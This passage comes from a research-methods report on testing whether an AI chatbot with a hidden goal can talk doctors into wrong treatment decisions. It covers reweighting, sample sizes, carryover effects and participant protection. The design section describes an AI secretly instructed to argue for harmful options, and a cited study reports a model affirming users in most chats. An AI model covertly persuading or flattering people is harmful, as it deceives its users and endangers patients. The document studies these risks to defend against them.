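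Time pressure and accountability could also combine in a safer way. An accountable doctor in a hurry might fall back on a standard protocol, which would protect her from a chatbot arguing for something unusual. She might also save her limited time for the patients who would suffer most from a mistake. However, the ratings collected by Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that following the protocol would only partly protect her from criticism, because raters judged doctors who followed it as less reasonable if the AI had disagreed.

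No published experiment appears to have varied both time pressure and accountability while an AI tried to persuade someone in conversation. Haduong and Smith came closest, since they tested a time limit and a financial penalty with the same participants and used explanations that supported wrong answers as well as right ones. But they never applied the limit and the penalty together, and participants couldn't question the AI. Haduong and Smith also cite a survey by Gazit and colleagues in which managers under pressure from responsibility made poorer use of AI advice. Those managers are accountable for real decisions, but they described what they would do, and people may behave differently when an AI is arguing with them and time is limited.

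## How to test whether the effects carry over to professionals

Researchers can estimate the effect on professionals by recalculating results from the public or by running a new experiment. Recalculating takes almost no effort, but it only works if professionals resemble people already in the sample.

### Reweighting results from the public

Suppose an experiment measures the persuasive effect separately for people who know little, something or a lot about medicine. Most doctors belong in the last group, so a researcher who wants to predict the effect on doctors can give that group more weight. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) sets out the general method. Applied to persuasion, the formula is:

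effect among professionals = sum over subgroups of (effect in subgroup × subgroup's share among professionals)

With invented numbers:

| Medical knowledge | Effect | Share of the public sample | Share of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 pp | 40% | 0% |
| Medium | 12 pp | 40% | 10% |
| High | 8 pp | 20% | 90% |

The average effect in the public sample is 14 × 0.4 + 12 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.2 = 12 pp. The prediction for doctors is 12 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.9 = 8.4 pp. The group with the 8 pp effect has 90% of the weight in that prediction but makes up only a fifth of the public sample.

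The calculation assumes that a doctor responds like a member of the public with the same knowledge score. *Estimating subgroup effects in generalizability and transportability analyses* (2021) would call the two groups "exchangeable" after accounting for the measured traits. But nobody in the sample had a medical degree, a duty to a patient or a license to lose, so the data can't show how these things change the effect. The formula would give 8.4 points whether the true effect on doctors were 2 points or 20, and recruiting more members of the public would not correct the error. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) offers a formal language for stating how two populations differ and working out which results carry over, but researchers still have to judge whether they have stated the right differences.

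The aircraft experiment with West Point cadets gives a rough idea of how wrong such a prediction can be. Researchers surveyed 9,000 members of the public for the original study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), and saw no reason to expect military staff to do the task differently. Kahn and colleagues drew their comparison group from that sample and matched it to the cadets, which had much the same effect as reweighting. A researcher with only that group's results would have predicted that cadets would follow wrong AI advice more than twice as often as they did.

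Comparing professionals with the public is only informative if the conversation clearly affects at least one of the groups, because two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. Joshua Kertzer's comparison of political elites and ordinary citizens found significant differences in only 12 percent of 162 paired effects, which seems to support using the public as a stand-in. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the treatments had no significant effect on either group. Among the 28 treatments that significantly affected the public, elites responded significantly differently to 12, or 43 percent. That figure may be too high, because selecting significant results favors overestimates of the public's response.

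### A direct experiment

A direct test would give professionals and the public the same persuasive conversation during the same period. In a version for doctors, each participant reads a case, records a first decision, and then chats with an AI secretly instructed to promote one treatment. The outcome is the treatment the participant orders after the chat.

The cases should be realistic and have known good answers. A panel of specialists can agree in advance which decisions are acceptable, using only the information available when the decision was made. The original patient's outcome is a poor guide, because patients sometimes die after the right treatment. The AI should promote a wrong option in a randomly chosen half of the cases and a right one in the rest. If it were always wrong, participants could learn to do the opposite. The mix also lets researchers check whether doctors who resist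 bad arguments reject good ones too.

Doctors should have the patient records, reference works and calculators they would use at work, and the software should log what they open. If doctors lacked these resources, the experiment would measure how they cope without their usual ways of checking claims.

Members of the public need cases they can understand, or a difference in ability will complicate the comparison with doctors, as it did with the cadets. Researchers could compare the two groups on a set of cases that both can solve after a short lesson, such as reading a dosing chart, and use a harder set for doctors only to measure the effect on their own work.

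A computer would decide at random which participants face a time limit and, independently, which are held accountable. For example, half the participants might get half the time that doctors typically needed in a pilot. A separately chosen half would be told before they start that they must explain their reasoning to a senior doctor whose opinion they don't know. Both doctors and members of the public should face these conditions. Profession can't be randomly assigned, so any remaining difference between the two groups would combine the effects of training, sense of duty and the kind of person who goes into medicine.

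The choice of comparison condition again determines what the result means:

| Comparison condition | What the difference from the persuasive AI measures |
|---|---|
| No adviser | The whole effect of giving people this AI |
| Neutral AI that discusses the case | The effect of the hidden goal |
| AI that recommends the same option once, without arguing | The effect of the argument, beyond the recommendation itself |
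| Human adviser promoting the same option | The AI's uplift over a person |

The third condition would separate persuasion from the mistaken advice that most studies of professionals have tested.

It is difficult to provide a neutral AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The average donation was £25.80 among people who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not significant.

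When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions averaged about £37, close to the human advisers' £36. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of chats, compared with 47 percent for the humans. A neutral AI might therefore mostly support a doctor's first idea. Researchers would have to record what it recommends during the conversations, since a test beforehand could give a quite different answer.

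Participants may also doubt that a human adviser is human. Only 64 percent of the people who had one believed it was a person, even though the researchers had promised that there was no deception. Researchers should ask participants what they thought they were talking to and check whether the results depend on their answers.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers make the screens look the same in every condition apart from the AI's help, keep the model version fixed, and measure participants' expertise and knowledge of AI before assigning them to conditions.

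### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance threshold, counting effects in either direction. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. With *n* people in each of two arms and the effect in SDs, the standard error is √(2/*n*), which gives:

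*n* = 2 × (2.8 / effect)²

Comparing two groups' effects takes four cells, because professionals and the public each need a persuasion arm and a comparison arm. Chance errors from all four cells add up, so the standard error is √(4/*n*):

*n* = 4 × (2.8 / difference)²

| Question | Size to detect | People per arm or cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conversation move professionals? | 0.36 SD | 121 | 242 |
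| Does it move them even slightly? | 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Does it move them less than the public? | Difference of 0.18 SD | 970 | 3,880 |
| Does a deadline change the effect on professionals? | Difference of 0.18 SD | 970 | 3,880 |
| Does accountability change what a deadline does? | Difference of 0.18 SD | 1,940 | 15,500 |

The 0.36 SD is the effect of the single overt conversation about basic income, and 0.18 SD is half that. When people split evenly on a yes-or-no decision, the SD is 50 percentage points, so 0.18 SD is 9 points. The last row needs eight experimental cells, which helps explain why nobody seems to have tested both pressures together during a persuasive conversation.

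Detecting a difference half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10 percent chance of detecting such a difference. If the difference is significant, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. According to the 2026 guidelines, testing for a difference takes about four times the sample, but by Gelman's reasoning that holds only if the difference is as large as the main effect. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims, which would raise the required sample from 970 to about 1,640.

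### When there are few professionals

The comparison with the public needs 1,940 professionals, and many professions can't supply that many. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets to take a 12-minute survey for course credit, and 236 (45 percent) took part. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 4,350 people, and senior doctors would probably be harder to recruit than cadets.

Recruiting 5,000 members of the public per arm would reduce the number of professionals needed in each arm from 970 to about 540. Recruiting even more members of the public could not reduce it below about 485.

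For a small profession, it makes more sense to measure the effect on the professionals alone, without comparing them with the public. That is also what a hospital needs to know, since it has to protect its doctors whether or not the public is easier to persuade. With 121 people per arm, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.25 SD on either side of the estimate. Adjusting for first answers roughly halves the number of people needed if those answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones (1 − 0.7² = 0.51).

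*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior and not pursue statistical power at all. Watching 20 doctors argue with a chatbot could reveal which checks they skip, but it couldn't establish whether doctors are hard to persuade, which a hospital would want to know before allowing the chatbot. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, more modestly recommends that small studies state what they lack the power to show.

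Giving each person several cases also saves people, though less than the number of cases suggests, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If each participant decides *k* cases under the same condition and the correlation between one person's decisions is *r*, the number of people needed shrinks to this fraction:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With eight cases and a correlation of 0.2, the fraction is 2.4 / 8 = 0.30, so 582 professionals could replace 1,940. If each person instead gets the persuasive AI in four cases and the comparison condition in the other four, personal habits cancel out and the fraction drops to (1 − *r*) / *k* = 0.10, or 194 professionals. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) used this kind of design in an experiment on automated nuclear weapons with 117 British members of parliament, who each saw all the versions in random order.

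These savings assume that the persuasive effect is about the same size for everyone. The eight cases should also come from a large pool, or the result may apply only to them. The figure of 194 also assumes that a conversation about one case doesn't affect how the person handles the next.

### When one case affects the next

That assumption is doubtful. A doctor who catches the AI in a mistake may distrust it for the rest of the session, and one who finds it helpful may stop checking. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behavior. They distinguish four effects. Suppose that, on the eighth case, doctors make these invented numbers of wrong decisions:

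| AI present | Wrong decisions on case 8 |
|---|---|
| Never | 20% |
| On case 8 only | 30% |
| On all eight cases | 36% |
| On cases 1 to 7 only | 23% |

The immediate effect of using the AI for the first time is 10 points. Having used it before adds a habituation effect of 6 points, for a global effect of 16. The skilling effect is what remains after the AI is removed. Here, doctors who had used the AI had an error rate 3 points higher than doctors who never had it.

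Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four. Some participants always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different points, and others stop using it at different points. However, spreading participants over so many schedules leaves fewer for each estimate.

The cheaper design, which switches the AI on and off at random from case to case, can give a biased answer. Suppose constant use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than they were at first. If they have the AI in only half the cases and the habit develops half as far, they become only 10 points more likely to agree. With an AI that always argues for the wrong answer, the study would miss 10 points of the harm.

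Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that the bias can go either way. They modeled judges who receive risk scores for defendants, and compared two hypothetical trials. In one, each of two judges sees scores in half of their cases. In the other, one judge always sees them and the other never does. The judges' responses to the scores could depend on the trial itself in three ways:

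- **Exposure:** Judges who see scores more often rely on them more, partly to treat cases consistently. The trial with mixed cases then understates the effect of introducing the scores everywhere.
- **Capacity:** Judges can act on only so many high-risk warnings and start to ignore them. The trial with mixed cases then overstates the effect.
- **Trust:** Judges who see the scores fail pay less attention to them. A trial with an unusually inaccurate tool would understate the effect of a better one.

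These are mathematical models and simulations based on data from a trial with a single judge, so they show what could happen rather than how judges behave. The trust model is the most relevant to a persuasion experiment, because planting errors in half the cases could make doctors more suspicious than they would be at work. The model applies only if doctors find out about the errors, so researchers should withhold the correct answers until the end or randomly assign who gets feedback.

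With too few participants, a design that removes bias can have a larger total error than one that doesn't. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge had a smaller total error than case-by-case assignment only with more than about 175 participants when habit formation was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak. Their calculations cover tools that give a single recommendation, so the thresholds may differ for a chatbot that argues.

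For most professions, a reasonable compromise is to keep each person in one condition for the whole session and analyze the first case separately. No earlier case can have affected the first decision, and the later cases would show whether the effect grows or fades. This design requires the 582 professionals in the example above rather than the 194.

If doctors on the same ward discuss cases, those in the comparison condition may hear the AI's arguments secondhand. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole wards or hospitals to a condition, but they then need more participants. Doctors who work together tend to make similar decisions, as one doctor does across several cases, so each additional doctor from the same group adds less information.

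### Protecting patients and participants

No real patient or client should depend on a decision in the experiment, so doctors would work on closed or invented cases in a system with no link to live records. A doctor could still believe a false claim about a drug after the experiment and act on it during the next shift. Using invented drugs would reduce this risk, but the researchers would then have to write reference entries for them, like those doctors normally consult.

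Maier and colleagues could promise participants an honest study because neither adviser had a hidden goal. Researchers running a persuasion experiment can't promise that, and revealing the adviser's goal in advance would spoil the experiment. They can disclose in the consent form that some advisers may give misleading information, and promise to reveal later which ones did. This warning will probably make participants warier than they are at work, so the experiment may underestimate the effect.

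Taking part could also damage participants' careers if their employers learned that they had been persuaded by a bad argument. The senior doctors who review the decisions should therefore come from outside the participant's workplace, and employers should never see individual results. Invitations should not come from a manager, because a manager may be hard to refuse.

Researchers should debrief participants before anyone returns to work. They should go through each case, give the right decision and correct every false or selective claim separately, then use a quiz to check that participants understood the corrections. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data. Researchers can't leave a doctor with a false belief for months to see how long it lasts. To study how long persuasion lasts, they could have the AI argue for one of two equally good treatments, so that a doctor who stays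 persuaded puts no patient at risk.
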